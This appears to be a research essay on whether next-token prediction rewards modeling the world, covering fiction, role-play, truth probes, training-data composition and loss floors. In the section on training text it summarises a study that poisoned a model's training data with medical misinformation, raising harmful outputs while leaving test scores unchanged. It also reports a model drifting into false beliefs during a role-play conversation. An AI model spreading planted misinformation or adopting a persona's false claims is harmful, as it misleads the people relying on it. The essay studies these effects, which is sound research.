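Suppose many people wrongly believe that hospitals admit more patients when the moon is full. A model would have to learn that admissions don't rise then to predict tables of daily admissions, and learn the misconception to predict forum posts. It could do both without connecting them, since predicting either kind of text doesn't require comparing the numbers in the tables with the claims in the posts. Text produced by measurements, programs or events can correct a shared error only if the model makes that connection.

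*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that models often fail to connect facts in this way. Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned base models with up to 4 billion parameters on family relationships among 512 people, whose names they had changed. They trained some models on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which leaves out the person in between. They also trained both groups on each individual relationship separately.

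When the researchers asked for grandparents that the training text had not identified as grandparents, the second group was right 73% of the time, and the first group almost never was. The first kind of sentence lets a model predict each name from the one just before it, so the model never has to combine two steps. In many tables, too, the previous rows are enough to predict the next one.

The models did not learn from either wording to infer that Dana is Ines's child from the fact that Ines is Dana's parent. But they learned about the families only from fine-tuning on a few fixed sentence patterns. Ordinary training text describes many subjects in tables, captions and prose on the same page, which gives a model more opportunities to connect these descriptions.

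## Fiction, hypotheticals and role-play

The truth of a sentence in a novel does not by itself affect whether the novelist writes it. Unlike a tide gauge, which can only log the height of the water, a novelist can write that the sea is made of milk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) describes a historical novelist who thinks she is inventing scenes that happen to match real events exactly. Her book is still fiction, and she would have written the same words if the events had never happened.

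Novels follow many of the real world's regularities. In most of them, dropped cups fall, insulted people get angry, and nobody is in two cities at once. A predictor without this information would do badly on fiction.

### The real world as the default

Arthur Conan Doyle never mentions Sherlock Holmes's liver, but readers can safely assume that Holmes has one. In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) offered a rule for such cases using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Something is true in a story if, among the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact, it is true in those that differ least from our own. Holmes has a liver under this rule because giving him one takes fewer changes to our world than leaving it out.

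The literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan (1980) gave this kind of rule its usual name, *minimal departure*, in *Fiction, Non-Factuals, and the Principle of Minimal Departure*. Readers assume that the world a text describes matches the real one except where the text departs from it. In an example from *Possible Worlds*, a handbook entry on the theory, a reader who reads about a winged horse imagines an ordinary horse with wings.

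Fiction's departures from reality also stay local, as the philosopher Stacie Friend argues in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, intelligent mice created the Earth as a supercomputer. Someone who tried to work out everything else that would differ in such a universe could not assume that even human psychology stayed the same. But readers use ordinary psychology to understand the hero, and the book would make no sense if they didn't.

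Some of a story's departures from the real world come from other stories. A dragon breathes fire even if its own story never mentions it, because dragons do so in other stories, as Lewis (1983) noted in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*. Departures can also conflict. Watson has only one wound, but Conan Doyle placed it in his shoulder at one point and his leg at another. An ideal predictor of a further Holmes story would split its probability between the two locations.

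To predict fiction, a model has to recognize the kind of story, track what the author has changed from the real world, and apply ordinary knowledge to the rest.

### One passage, word by word

Suppose a story begins:

"In the kingdom of Orrel, dropped things fell up. Anna knocked her cup off the table. It hit the ceiling and smashed. Her mother sighed and fetched a ladder."

| Word | What helps predict it |
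|---|---|
| "Orrel" | The genre, which makes an invented name likely but doesn't determine which one |
| "up" | Very little, since this is the author's own invention |
| "table" | Where people put cups |
| "ceiling" | The departure, and the fact that rooms have ceilings |
| "smashed" | What happens to china when it hits something hard |
| "sighed" | How parents react to broken cups |
| "ladder" | The departure, and the fact that people can't reach most ceilings |

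A predictor needs both the story's departure from reality and ordinary knowledge, as some invented numbers illustrate. In other stories, a cup knocked off a table might hit the ceiling one time in a thousand. A predictor that ignores the first sentence then has a loss of 10 bits on "ceiling", while one that gives the word a 90% probability has a loss of 0.15 bits. At "smashed", a predictor that treats anything as possible in Orrel might spread its probability evenly over 16 verbs, for a loss of 4 bits. One that still uses the fact that china breaks might give "smashed" a 50% probability, for a loss of 1 bit.

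Applying too much physics would also make a model's predictions worse. The author has changed only what happens to dropped things in Orrel, and few authors would take the idea further. A model that worked out the full consequences of upward gravity would put Anna and the table on the ceiling too.

The opening words suggest a fairy tale, which makes "fell up" less surprising than it would be in a news report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no feature of style or syntax is a sure sign of fiction, because nonfiction writers can copy any of them. A predictor therefore has to infer the genre as a latent variable, as it does the date of writing.

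Whether a text is fiction often makes little difference to predicting the next token. Fiction takes the form of factual assertion, as Ryan points out in *Possible Worlds and Cognition*, and its readers don't have to sort the facts from the inventions. "Anna knocked her cup off the table" could come from a novel or a memoir, and "It hit the" would be just as likely to follow in either.

Knowledge of social life carries over in the same way. Friend describes a 1992 experiment by Gernsbacher, Goldsmith and Robertson, in which people read about Tom, who steals money from the shop where his friend Joe works. Joe loses his job over the missing money. People were quicker to read a sentence about how long Tom's feelings would last if it mentioned guilt than if it mentioned an emotion that didn't fit, such as pride. A language model that has to predict the word "guilt" needs the same information about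 how people feel when a friend is punished for something they did.

### What the author takes to be real

Authors draw on the real world as they believe it to be when they write fiction. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake killed someone by climbing down a bell-rope. Many readers think Conan Doyle had a Russell's viper in mind. That species cannot climb ropes, so if the facts about snakes carry over into the story, Holmes got the case wrong.

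To avoid this result, Lewis proposed a second analysis, which replaces the actual world with the worlds where the author's community's openly shared beliefs are true. Holmes is then right, because Conan Doyle's readers saw no reason why such a snake couldn't climb a rope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they may have come to believe this only because they trusted the author.

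The second analysis also has odd results. It implies that God exists in every Victorian novel that does not address the question, because Victorian England was openly religious. Friend keeps real-world facts as the default and accepts that a story then includes countless truths that neither its author nor its readers could know.

Philosophers ask what is true in a story, whereas a predictor must predict what the author will write next. If it relied on information about real vipers, it would wrongly predict that Watson would report that Holmes had blundered.

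Fiction still contains evidence about the world. Lewis notes that authors and readers may have an understanding that a story will not depart from what the author believes on general questions. A reader could then learn from a well-informed novelist how lawyers or sailors work. But Lewis warns that fiction can spread error in the same way if the author is mistaken.

### Hypotheticals and games

Thought experiments and other hypotheticals also depart from the facts, but they usually mark the departure with words such as "suppose" or "would". Ryan treats them as statements about the actual world, whereas a novel creates a world for its own sake. The writer of a hypothetical often wants to know what would really follow. An astronomer might write, "If the Moon had twice its mass, its pull would raise the ocean tides about twice as high." Training rewards a model for predicting the second "twice",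 which follows from the laws of physics even though the Moon doesn't have that mass. Such hypotheticals can reward knowledge of cause and effect more strictly than a fairy tale does, because the writer works out consequences that a storyteller would ignore.

In a transcript of a tabletop role-playing game, players describe what their characters do and roll dice to determine whether it works. "The goblin is dead" is true only in the game, but it rules out most sentences in which the goblin attacks someone. A predictor has to track the state of play, as the Othello networks tracked the board. No information about the real world would help it predict a fair dice roll.

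### No label for the real world

A model can use the same information about porcelain to predict a fairy tale, a realistic novel and a news report. It benefits each time from tracking what is true in the world the text describes, but it does not need to label any of these worlds as real to predict the next word.

Germany lost the Second World War, but won it in Philip K. Dick's novel *The Man in the High Castle*. A model can predict both history books and the novel by using the outcome that fits each. It would make the same predictions if it treated the history books as describing just one more world, with a lot of text about it.

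Next-token prediction rewards telling fiction from reality when a text moves between them. A historical novelist may explain in a closing note which characters were real people. Encyclopedia articles about films go from the plot to the production, and fans argue about whether a scene is physically possible. Suppose half of the characters in a historical novel were real. Each time the novelist classifies one as real or invented in the note, a predictor that cannot tell which are real has a loss of 1 bit, and one that can has a loss close to zero.

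Predicting such text rewards information about which things people regard as invented, so a legendary king counts as real if historians wrongly believe that he existed. A fabricated news report may contain no shift between worlds. The *Washington Post* published Janet Cooke's 1980 article "Jimmy's World" as fact, although she had made up much of it. The article won a Pulitzer Prize, which she later returned.

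### Fictional and invented statements

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, including some that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some of these were about well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom, the cartoon character SpongeBob's home, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used newly invented names, such as the claim that Norminsk is in Jamoates.

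The researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabeled the fictional or the invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many true statements it no longer classified as true. In the typical model, this happened to fewer than 2% of the true statements about cities, 4% about medicines and 8% about word meanings.

These low figures don't show that models represent fiction as a separate category. The researchers kept the labels on the true statements when they retrained the probe, so it was still being trained to classify them correctly. A more direct test would be to train a probe only on real cities, then check whether it separates correct from incorrect statements about Bikini Bottom. If it did, the model's representation of truth would seem to apply within stories too.

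Statements in the prompt had much larger effects. Dies and colleagues put 100 fictional or invented statements before a true one and asked whether it was true, false or neither. The table gives the percentage of true statements that the median model had called true without the extra text but no longer did with it:

| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names that resemble real ones | 51% | 49% |
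| Invented names that resemble fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| All fictional statements | 27% | 34% |
| Only those that are correct in the fiction | 17% | 29% |

Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, and minimal departure may explain why familiarity would matter. A model can associate Bikini Bottom with a cartoon and leave its information about Indian cities unchanged, but it has no known story to associate with Norminsk. After 100 sentences about places like Norminsk, it might predict that the whole document, including the question, is about an invented world. It could then stop classifying a statement as true while still retaining the fact. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

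The researchers also couldn't inspect the training text to confirm which statements were familiar, so they assumed that it included well-known fiction. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses invented names of the same kind and filters them with place-name databases and web searches, but it cannot guarantee that none appeared in training.

As a check, Dies and colleagues measured how much probability the models gave to the key words in each statement. True statements ranked highest on average, followed by false, fictional and invented statements. False claims about real things were thus more predictable than correct claims about fictional things, perhaps because the names of real countries and diseases are so common.

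### Role-play

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed that a chatbot's apparent beliefs are best understood as those of a character it is playing. This is close to Andreas's view that a model's only beliefs are those of the author it is simulating. On the role-play view, a conversation with a chatbot resembles fiction in which the model writes one of the parts.

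*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, which Shanahan co-wrote, tested how much playing a role changes what a model represents as factual. The researchers trained a probe on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model, to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. A first version gave reversed results when the prompt set up an "opposite day" on which every answer should be wrong. The researchers therefore added such prompts to the training data so that the probe could not rely on which answer the prompt called for.

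They then fed the model a conversation in which it seemed to praise the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. On questions about chakras, the improved probe now tended to rate the false answers as more factual than the true ones. Its results for basic science questions hardly changed. The model's own answers followed the same pattern:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
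|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90% | 63% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

Minimal departure predicts this result. The character's claims replaced the facts about chakras and partly replaced the facts about the model, while nearly everything else stayed the same. The activations changed somewhat less in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and only a little in a 4-billion-parameter one, so smaller models may be worse at adopting a role.

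Stories had much less effect. The probe's results barely changed when a user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one about a civilization inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma. The researchers suggest that models adapt more when a conversation casts them in a role than when the pretense is explicit.

When the question is asked may also matter. The user asked it after the story had ended and the text had returned to the real world, whereas the chakra conversation was still going on. An ideal predictor would switch back in the first case and stay in character in the second. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have a character inside the sun ask the question before the story ends. They would also need more than two stories, and a base model, since post-training may have taught Gemma to treat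 a user's questions as about the real world.

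## How much training text depends on whether its claims are true

If china did not break, the word "smashed" would probably not appear in the story about Orrel, but the kingdom's name would be the same. The pressure to model the world depends on how many tokens would change if the facts were different, and on how many bits a predictor saves on those tokens by having information about the facts.

### A counterfactual definition

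A token depends on a fact if its probability would have been different had the fact been otherwise. For a fact F with two possible values, f and f′, this means

P(next | prefix, set F = f) ≠ P(next | prefix, set F = f′)

Here "set" means changing the fact itself and letting the consequences follow, while keeping the prefix the same. This is different from learning the fact. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but turning its needle by hand would not cause one.

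A fact can affect a token by changing what the author believes. If antibiotics killed viruses, trials would have shown it, textbook authors would have read about the trials, and they would have written "Yes". A fact can also affect a token without changing that belief. In the tutorial whose author miscounted the steps of a loop, a different program would have printed a different digit, whatever the author expected.

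Some claims about a subject don't depend on the facts in either way. The forum user who recovered from a cold after taking antibiotics would have recovered, and written "Yes", whether or not antibiotics kill viruses.

Text can also depend on a fact that doesn't help a model predict the text. The textbook's "No" depends on the fact, but a model that has memorized the usual answer wouldn't predict "No" any better by using the fact.

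| Kind of token | Example | Does it depend on the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| States no claim | "Thanks in advance" | No |
| Belief and fact agree | "No" in the textbook | Usually, through the author's belief |
| Divergent claim | "Yes" on the forum | Sometimes. A liar's words often do, because the liar is avoiding the truth |
| World-written text | The program's output | Yes, even if the author's belief stays fixed |

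### A real passage

Most tokens in a factual text don't convey its facts. The article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* uses 96 words to describe a 2025 study in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to a model's training text. According to the article, the misinformation made up only 0.001% of that text, but harmful completions increased by 4.8%. The model's scores on standard tests did not change. Alber and colleagues also built a filter to catch the harmful responses.

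| Words in the passage | Kind | What would have changed them |
|---|---|---|
| "Despite this", "even though" | No claim | A different writing style |
| "high performance" | No claim that anyone could check precisely | A different opinion of the filter |
| "biomedical knowledge graphs" | Belief and fact agree, as far as one can tell | A different design for the filter |
| "4.8%", "unchanged" | Belief and fact agree, as far as one can tell | Different results |
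| "81.3%" | Probably a divergent claim | Different results, or more careful copying |

Five percentages and the words "increased" and "unchanged" make up 7 of the passage's 96 words. These seven contain nearly all of the experimental setting and results that someone could check against the original study.

The last three percentages describe the filter. Precision (P) is the share of flagged responses that were really harmful, recall (R) is the share of harmful responses that the filter flagged, and the F1 score combines them:

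F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The article reports a precision of 81.3%, a recall of 91.9% and an F1 score of 85.7%, but that precision and recall would give an F1 score of 86.3%. A precision of 80.3% would fit, so "81.3%" is probably a copying error. The figures could also be averages over several tests, which need not satisfy the F1 formula.

If "81.3%" is an error, it still depends on the filter's actual precision, since anyone describing a filter with a precision of 60% would be very unlikely to write "81.3%". The error also makes the next number harder to predict. A predictor that used the formula to calculate the recall from the other two figures would get 90.6%, and so would assign a low probability to the 91.9% that follows. With a precision of 80.3%, the same calculation gives 91.9%.

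A program presumably calculated these numbers for the original study, but in this passage they depend on what the article's authors read and typed, so none of them is strictly world-written.

### What the web consists of

Classifying one passage takes several minutes, so nobody can do the same by hand for a whole corpus. Researchers have instead classified web pages automatically. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, divided a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats. A large Llama model labeled a sample of pages, and a small classifier learned to imitate it. When the Llama model was confident, the classifier chose the same format 91.8% of the time. The 24 formats fall into a few broad groups:

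| Format | Share of corpus | What the claims mostly depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs, comments, user reviews, question-and-answer forums | 33.9% | What individuals have experienced or heard |
| News articles, other nonfiction, knowledge articles, academic writing | 21.9% | Reporting, research and other people's writing |
| Product pages, organizations' news and self-descriptions, spam and ads | 18.8% | What the organization knows and wants readers to believe |
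| Structured data | 2.1% | Measurements and records, but also definitions in glossaries |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | The author's inventions and ordinary knowledge |
| Other formats, such as content listings, tutorials and transcripts | 21.5% | Varies |

These shares give only a rough idea of how much text depends on facts. Numbers that record facts about the world also appear outside structured data, for example in match reports and research papers, and a personal blog may contain many true statements about the author's life that appear in no other text. The corpus also contains only web pages, while developers often add code and books to their training data.

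Developers can change the mix of training text considerably by filtering. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that favors educational text, would raise the share of knowledge articles from 3.6% to 15.2% and of academic writing from 2.7% to 9.7%. Another popular filter, DCLM-fasttext, would raise the share of comment sections from 8.3% to 12.4% and of creative writing from 1.9% to 5.4%. The pages a developer selects therefore partly determine how much a model benefits from information about the world.

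*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) also labels documents for technical correctness. A small model graded each of its 23.6 billion web documents on a five-point scale from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct", unless it found too little to judge. To see whether such labels are reliable, the researchers compared the labels of three language models with those of two reference models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three models scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on correctness for a random set of documents, and averaged between 0.70 and 0.80 across all twelve categories of label.

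Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a grade is right, because the models may share misconceptions. Hojel and colleagues did compare the models with human annotators, but only on four other categories. A single grade for a whole document also cannot show how many of its sentences are false, or whether it quotes a false claim to refute it.

Removing duplicates eliminated 71.6% of the documents they started with, so a rumor that thousands of websites copied word for word may be much rarer in training text than on the web. A rumor that people retell in their own words is more likely to survive.

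Neither set of labels identifies the sentences that state checkable claims. Subject labels are not a good substitute, because a page about football can depend on facts as much as a page about medicine. Mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of the web archive that Hojel and colleagues used, and health makes up 6.5% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus, but these shares don't measure how much of the text depends on facts.

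### Counting false claims

One way to estimate how much text is false is to start from errors that an official body has already corrected. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched four public datasets for such errors:

| Corrected texts that Gracia searched for | Dataset | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| 2,082 errors in EU laws | A collection of EU legal texts | 1,989 (95.5%) |
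| 1,764 errors in EU laws | French and Italian web pages | At least 124 (7.0%) |
| 2,321 errors in Internet standards | A sample of English web pages | At least 60 (2.6%) |
| 38,422 retracted papers | A collection of scientific papers | About 12,200 (32%) |

For an estimated 79% of the retracted papers that were present, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

These percentages measure how often a known error survives, not how much of the text is wrong. The 124 errors in EU laws came from a search of 599 million web pages, so they make up a tiny share of that text. But the method misses every error that no official body has corrected, including nearly everything people get wrong on forums. Retracted papers are not necessarily false, since only 27% of the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results, while others cited problems such as plagiarism or duplicate publication.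 Gracia used a single AI model for nearly all the reading and classification, and six of the study's planned quality checks failed.

The legal errors are still useful examples of divergent claims. The French text of one EU directive was officially published with a minimum period of one year for keeping certain records, but the correct period is two years. A website that copies the original text will also contain "one". To predict the copy, a model needs information about the published text, and the correct period doesn't help.

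Gracia asked five chat models 59 questions about such corrections. The models gave neither version in 57% of their answers. When they did give one, they gave the erroneous version 45% of the time. Shown both versions side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, close to chance. When each version was labeled with its date and status, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The models could use information about which version applied, but they seem not to have learned it for these obscure details.

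In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured false claims more directly, by having Gemini-3-Flash count them in each of a sample of web documents. They tested whether these counts could help an automated search find better rules for selecting training text. The two best rules the search found used features such as a document's length, the variety of its wording and how predictable it was to a small model, but not the number of false claims.

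This is only weak evidence that false claims matter little for prediction. Most documents may have had no count for the search to use, and the networks used to test each rule were small. One of the rules was also meant to lower the loss on held-out text from the same corpus. That text presumably contains the same kinds of mistakes, so removing false claims from the training text would probably not help a model predict it.

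Alber and colleagues' experiment does not measure how common misinformation is, because they added the misinformation themselves. The certain-false labels in MAVEN-FACT do not measure this either, because they mark events that did not happen rather than authors' mistakes.

### Which tokens a model can still learn

*Rho-1* (2024) examined the loss on individual tokens instead of the content of documents. It tracked a one-billion-parameter model's loss on about 320,000 test tokens as the model was trained further on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The loss stayed low throughout for 51% of the test tokens, fell notably for 26%, rose for 12%, and stayed high for 11%.

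The 26% may include tokens whose loss fell because the model learned grammar, notation or an author's habits, so it isn't the share of text that depends on facts. It also leaves some facts out. A fact the model had already learned would be among the 51%, and one it was too small to learn could be among the 11%, along with invented names that no predictor could have known.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on the average loss alone. It describes an artificial task with ten levels of difficulty, where each example has one correct answer. The loss on each answer fell mostly during a limited period of training. These periods came at different times for different answers, so the average loss over many answers fell smoothly. If natural text behaves similarly, a model could learn a fact quite suddenly without any visible change in its average loss.

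### The accounting

The total saving from information about facts is a sum over kinds of text:

saving per token = Σ_k s_k × b_k

Here s_k is the share of tokens of kind k, and b_k is the average number of bits that information about the facts saves on each of those tokens, compared with a predictor that already models the authors' opinions as well as the text allows.

The value of b is zero or close to it for tokens that state no claim, and close to zero for well-known claims, such as the capital of France, because a model of opinion already predicts them. On new questions with two possible answers and authors who are right 80% of the time, b was 0.28 bits. For a new program's output, it can be several bits per token. For a misconception, b can be negative if the model has learned the fact but wrongly predicts that the author knows it too.

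Suppose, for illustration, that knowing the facts saves 0.3 bits more than modeling opinion alone on 0.1% of tokens, and nothing more on the rest. The average saving is then 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003 bits per token. A corpus of ten trillion tokens would still contain ten billion such tokens, for a total saving of 3 billion bits.

Both assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The table gives the average saving per token, with the total for ten trillion tokens in brackets:

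| Share of tokens | 0.03 bits saved on each | 0.3 bits saved on each | 3 bits saved on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.000003 (30 million) | 0.00003 (300 million) | 0.0003 (3 billion) |
| 0.1% | 0.00003 (300 million) | 0.0003 (3 billion) | 0.003 (30 billion) |
| 1% | 0.0003 (3 billion) | 0.003 (30 billion) | 0.03 (300 billion) |

The largest figure is 10,000 times the smallest, and none of the measurements above narrows the range much. World-written text could push the total toward the upper end. Structured data makes up 2.1% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus. If a tenth of the tokens in that data were readings, and modeling the underlying process saved 1 bit on each, those readings alone would contribute 0.0021 bits per token across the corpus, seven times the figure in the middle of the table.

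The result also depends on whether facts or opinions are counted first. The two carry much of the same information, and the formula counts all of that shared information as opinion. Counting facts first would make their figure much larger without changing the total.

### Negligible or large

Reducing loss by 0.0003 bits per token saves about one bit every 3,300 tokens, or several pages of text. A developer comparing two models by average loss would probably never notice the difference and could reasonably call it negligible, especially next to the gains from making models larger.

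Someone who thinks of training as compression can reasonably call the same saving large. If storing a fact takes 100 bits, a saving of 3 billion bits would offset the storage of 30 million facts. At 0.3 bits saved per token, each fact would have to help with about 333 tokens on average. A fact that comes up only ten times would save 3 bits, far less than the space it takes up. Compression therefore favors facts and rules that help with many different claims. How antibiotics work is relevant to questions about colds, flu, ear infections and farm animals, while the retention period in one EU directive is relevant to almost nothing else.

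Compression is an imperfect guide to training, which adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text rather than storing every fact that would save more bits than it takes up. A fact that rarely helps prediction provides a training signal only rarely, and other signals may drown it out. The small network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained did learn from a possible saving of 0.08 bits, but slowly, and it had far less to learn than a large language model does.

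A model may still learn a fact even if the average saving from it is tiny. The average is small because the saving is zero on nearly all tokens, but on the few where the fact matters, the model may predict much worse without it. Alber and colleagues' result supports this, since text that made up only 0.001% of the training data changed what the model wrote about medicine without changing its test scores. That text was false, though, so rare misinformation can affect what a model learns just as rare measurements can.

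The 0.3 bits is the most uncertain number in the example, and researchers could estimate it. They could take a random sample of tokens from a corpus, have people mark those that state checkable claims, and measure how much a model's loss on them falls when the prefix includes the relevant fact. However, stating a fact in the prefix also suggests that the author believes it, so they would need a second version of each prefix that states what such authors usually believe, and a third that states both the fact and the usual belief. The difference in loss between the second and third versions would estimate how much the fact adds to a model of opinion.

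## What the remaining loss of strong predictors consists of

Whether 0.0003 bits per token is a lot depends partly on the rest of a model's loss. The loss is the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler penalty for predicting the wrong probabilities. The entropy is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor has because a prefix rarely determines what its author will write next. The penalty is the reducible loss, which a better model could remove.

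Researchers can measure the total loss but not its two parts, because they don't know the true probabilities. The best existing model's loss is therefore only an upper limit on the irreducible part, and a closer estimate requires extrapolation.

### Guessing games

The mathematician Claude Shannon published the best-known early estimate of the entropy of English in 1951. He asked people to guess a text letter by letter and counted how many guesses each letter took. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that he put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

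*Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* reproduces one set of his counts. People got 80% of the letters on the first guess and another 7% on the second. The entropy of these counts, 1.24 bits, is the upper bound, because someone who always guessed in the same order could rebuild the text from the counts alone. The lower bound, 0.65 bits, would be exact only if the possible letters at each position were all equally likely.

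Counting guesses does not show how confident people were in each one. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had people bet on the next symbol instead, at odds that paid 27 times the stake for a correct choice among 27 symbols. If a player's capital grows from 1 to S after n bets, the estimate is

H = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S

A player who breaks even gives an estimate of 4.75 bits per character, which is the entropy of random letters. The better the player predicts, the faster their capital grows and the lower the estimate. Cover and King got 1.25 bits per character.

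Language models can play the same game with much more text. Shannon believed that the entropy leveled off after about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested four open models and found that their loss after 100 characters was within his bounds. On web pages, however, the loss was still falling slowly after 10,000 characters. The irreducible loss therefore depends on how much preceding text the predictor is given, so English has no single value for it.

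### Fitted floors

Most recent estimates come from scaling laws, which are formulas for how the loss falls as developers use larger models and more training text. The best known is from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and used the results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, their formula is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

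As N and D grow, the last two terms approach zero, leaving E as the estimate of the irreducible loss.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got a higher floor, 1.82 nats per token instead of 1.69. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. With Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter, the two fits divide the loss as follows:

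| Part of the loss (bits per token) | Original fit | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 2.44 | 2.62 |
| Limited model size | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Limited training text | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Total | 2.77 | 2.85 |

Under the re-estimate, about 92% of Chinchilla's loss was irreducible, compared with 88% under the original fit. The re-estimate implies that an ideal predictor would, on average, be as uncertain as if six tokens were equally likely.

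The leading laboratories no longer publish such losses for their newest models, so outside researchers have to use open models. Some open projects release a lot of data. For example, the page for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model in the Delphi series, links to the data behind the project's scaling charts.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses Delphi and several other open model families to estimate a floor on the loss for web pages collected in August 2026. Its best estimate is 0.46 bits per byte (a byte is usually one character of English), with a plausible range of 0.38 to 0.48. The curves alone are consistent with a floor as high as 0.51, but a model had already achieved a loss of 0.48, which rules out anything higher. The best estimate is below Shannon's lower bound, though the models had far more context than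 his players and were predicting a different kind of text.

The largest Delphi model, with 9.7 billion parameters, has a loss of 0.64 bits per byte, still well above this floor. The best estimate is that 29% of this loss is reducible, with a plausible range of 25% to 42%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results.

The estimated floor depends as much on the choice of text as on the choice of data points. For educational web pages with at most 512 bytes of context, the same researchers used a floor of 0.59 bits per byte. The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve. The researchers could not tell whether the whole reducible loss follows a single power law or the sum of two, because both fit about equally well. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists several other formulas that researchers have proposed in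 place of Chinchilla's.

### Causes of the remaining loss

A fitted floor is a single number and gives no information about what causes the loss. Suppose a travel blogger writes, "My cousin Petra rolled a six and won again. Lunch was lovely. The village church dates from 1387." The table illustrates the main causes with this passage and two other examples.

| Cause | Example | What would reduce the loss |
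|---|---|---|
| Free choice of wording | "lovely", where "delicious" would also fit | Learning the blogger's habits, though only in part |
| Private facts about the author | "Petra" | Earlier text that mentions her |
| Randomness | "six" | Nothing, if the die is fair |
| Hard computation | The output of a long program | More calculation for each token |
| Rare knowledge | "1387" | More training text about the village, or a model with more room to store it |
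| Errors about the world | A wrong prediction of whether antibiotics will shorten colds in a trial | Learning how antibiotics work |

Loss from wording, private facts and randomness is mostly irreducible, as is much of the loss from authors' mistakes. When authors were right 80% of the time, a predictor given the correct answer still had a loss of 0.72 bits.

A program's output has no entropy given its code and input, but if the calculation is too hard for any model that is practical to build, the measured losses will level off above the true floor, and a curve fitted to them will include the difference in its estimate of irreducible loss. The same happens with the date of the church if it appears nowhere in the training text. A fitted floor therefore estimates what models of a certain kind cannot learn from a certain corpus, and what they cannot learn may include many facts about the world.

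No study described here measures how much each of these causes contributes to the floor, but differences between kinds of text offer a clue. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) estimated that the loss of a small open model would approach 1.20 bits per character for poetry, 0.72 for web pages and 0.69 for Wikipedia with unlimited context. Poets choose their words more freely than encyclopedia editors do, which would explain the order. Scheibner and colleagues found a similar difference, but caution that it could also reflect how much of each genre the models had been trained on.

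The slow decline in loss over thousands of characters may come partly from private facts. Once the blogger has mentioned Petra, her name is easier to predict. Scheibner and colleagues suggest that a text may have a constant hidden variable, which a model can estimate more precisely as it reads. An author's beliefs and habits would be such a variable, but so would the subject of the text.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues examined the reducible part of the loss by comparing models that differed only in the random choices made during training. When such models disagree about the next token, they cannot all be right, so some of their loss must be reducible. This disagreement accounted for only 9% to 14% of the reducible loss in the largest Delphi models, depending on the floor. The rest comes from errors that all the models share, so a token that every model predicts poorly could still be predictable.

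### Where larger models gain

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed individual tokens in models with 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. If the smallest model had stopped improving on a token after the first tenth of training, the larger models had too. But the largest model had also stopped improving on many tokens that the smaller models were still getting better at predicting. Larger models seem to finish learning the same tokens sooner, along with additional ones.

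Some tokens became harder for the 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict as its training continued. In larger models, the same tokens became harder at first and then easier. A model that learned a popular misconception, and later learned which authors reject it, could produce this pattern. Many other kinds of learning could also produce it, and the researchers found it hard to identify what the tokens had in common.

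*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compared two models that differed in the scale of their starting parameters, not in size. The better model's lower average loss came from large gains on a minority of tokens, which, according to the researchers, were moderately difficult and depended on earlier context. If larger models improve in a similar way, a small drop in average loss could come from a large improvement on a few kinds of token.

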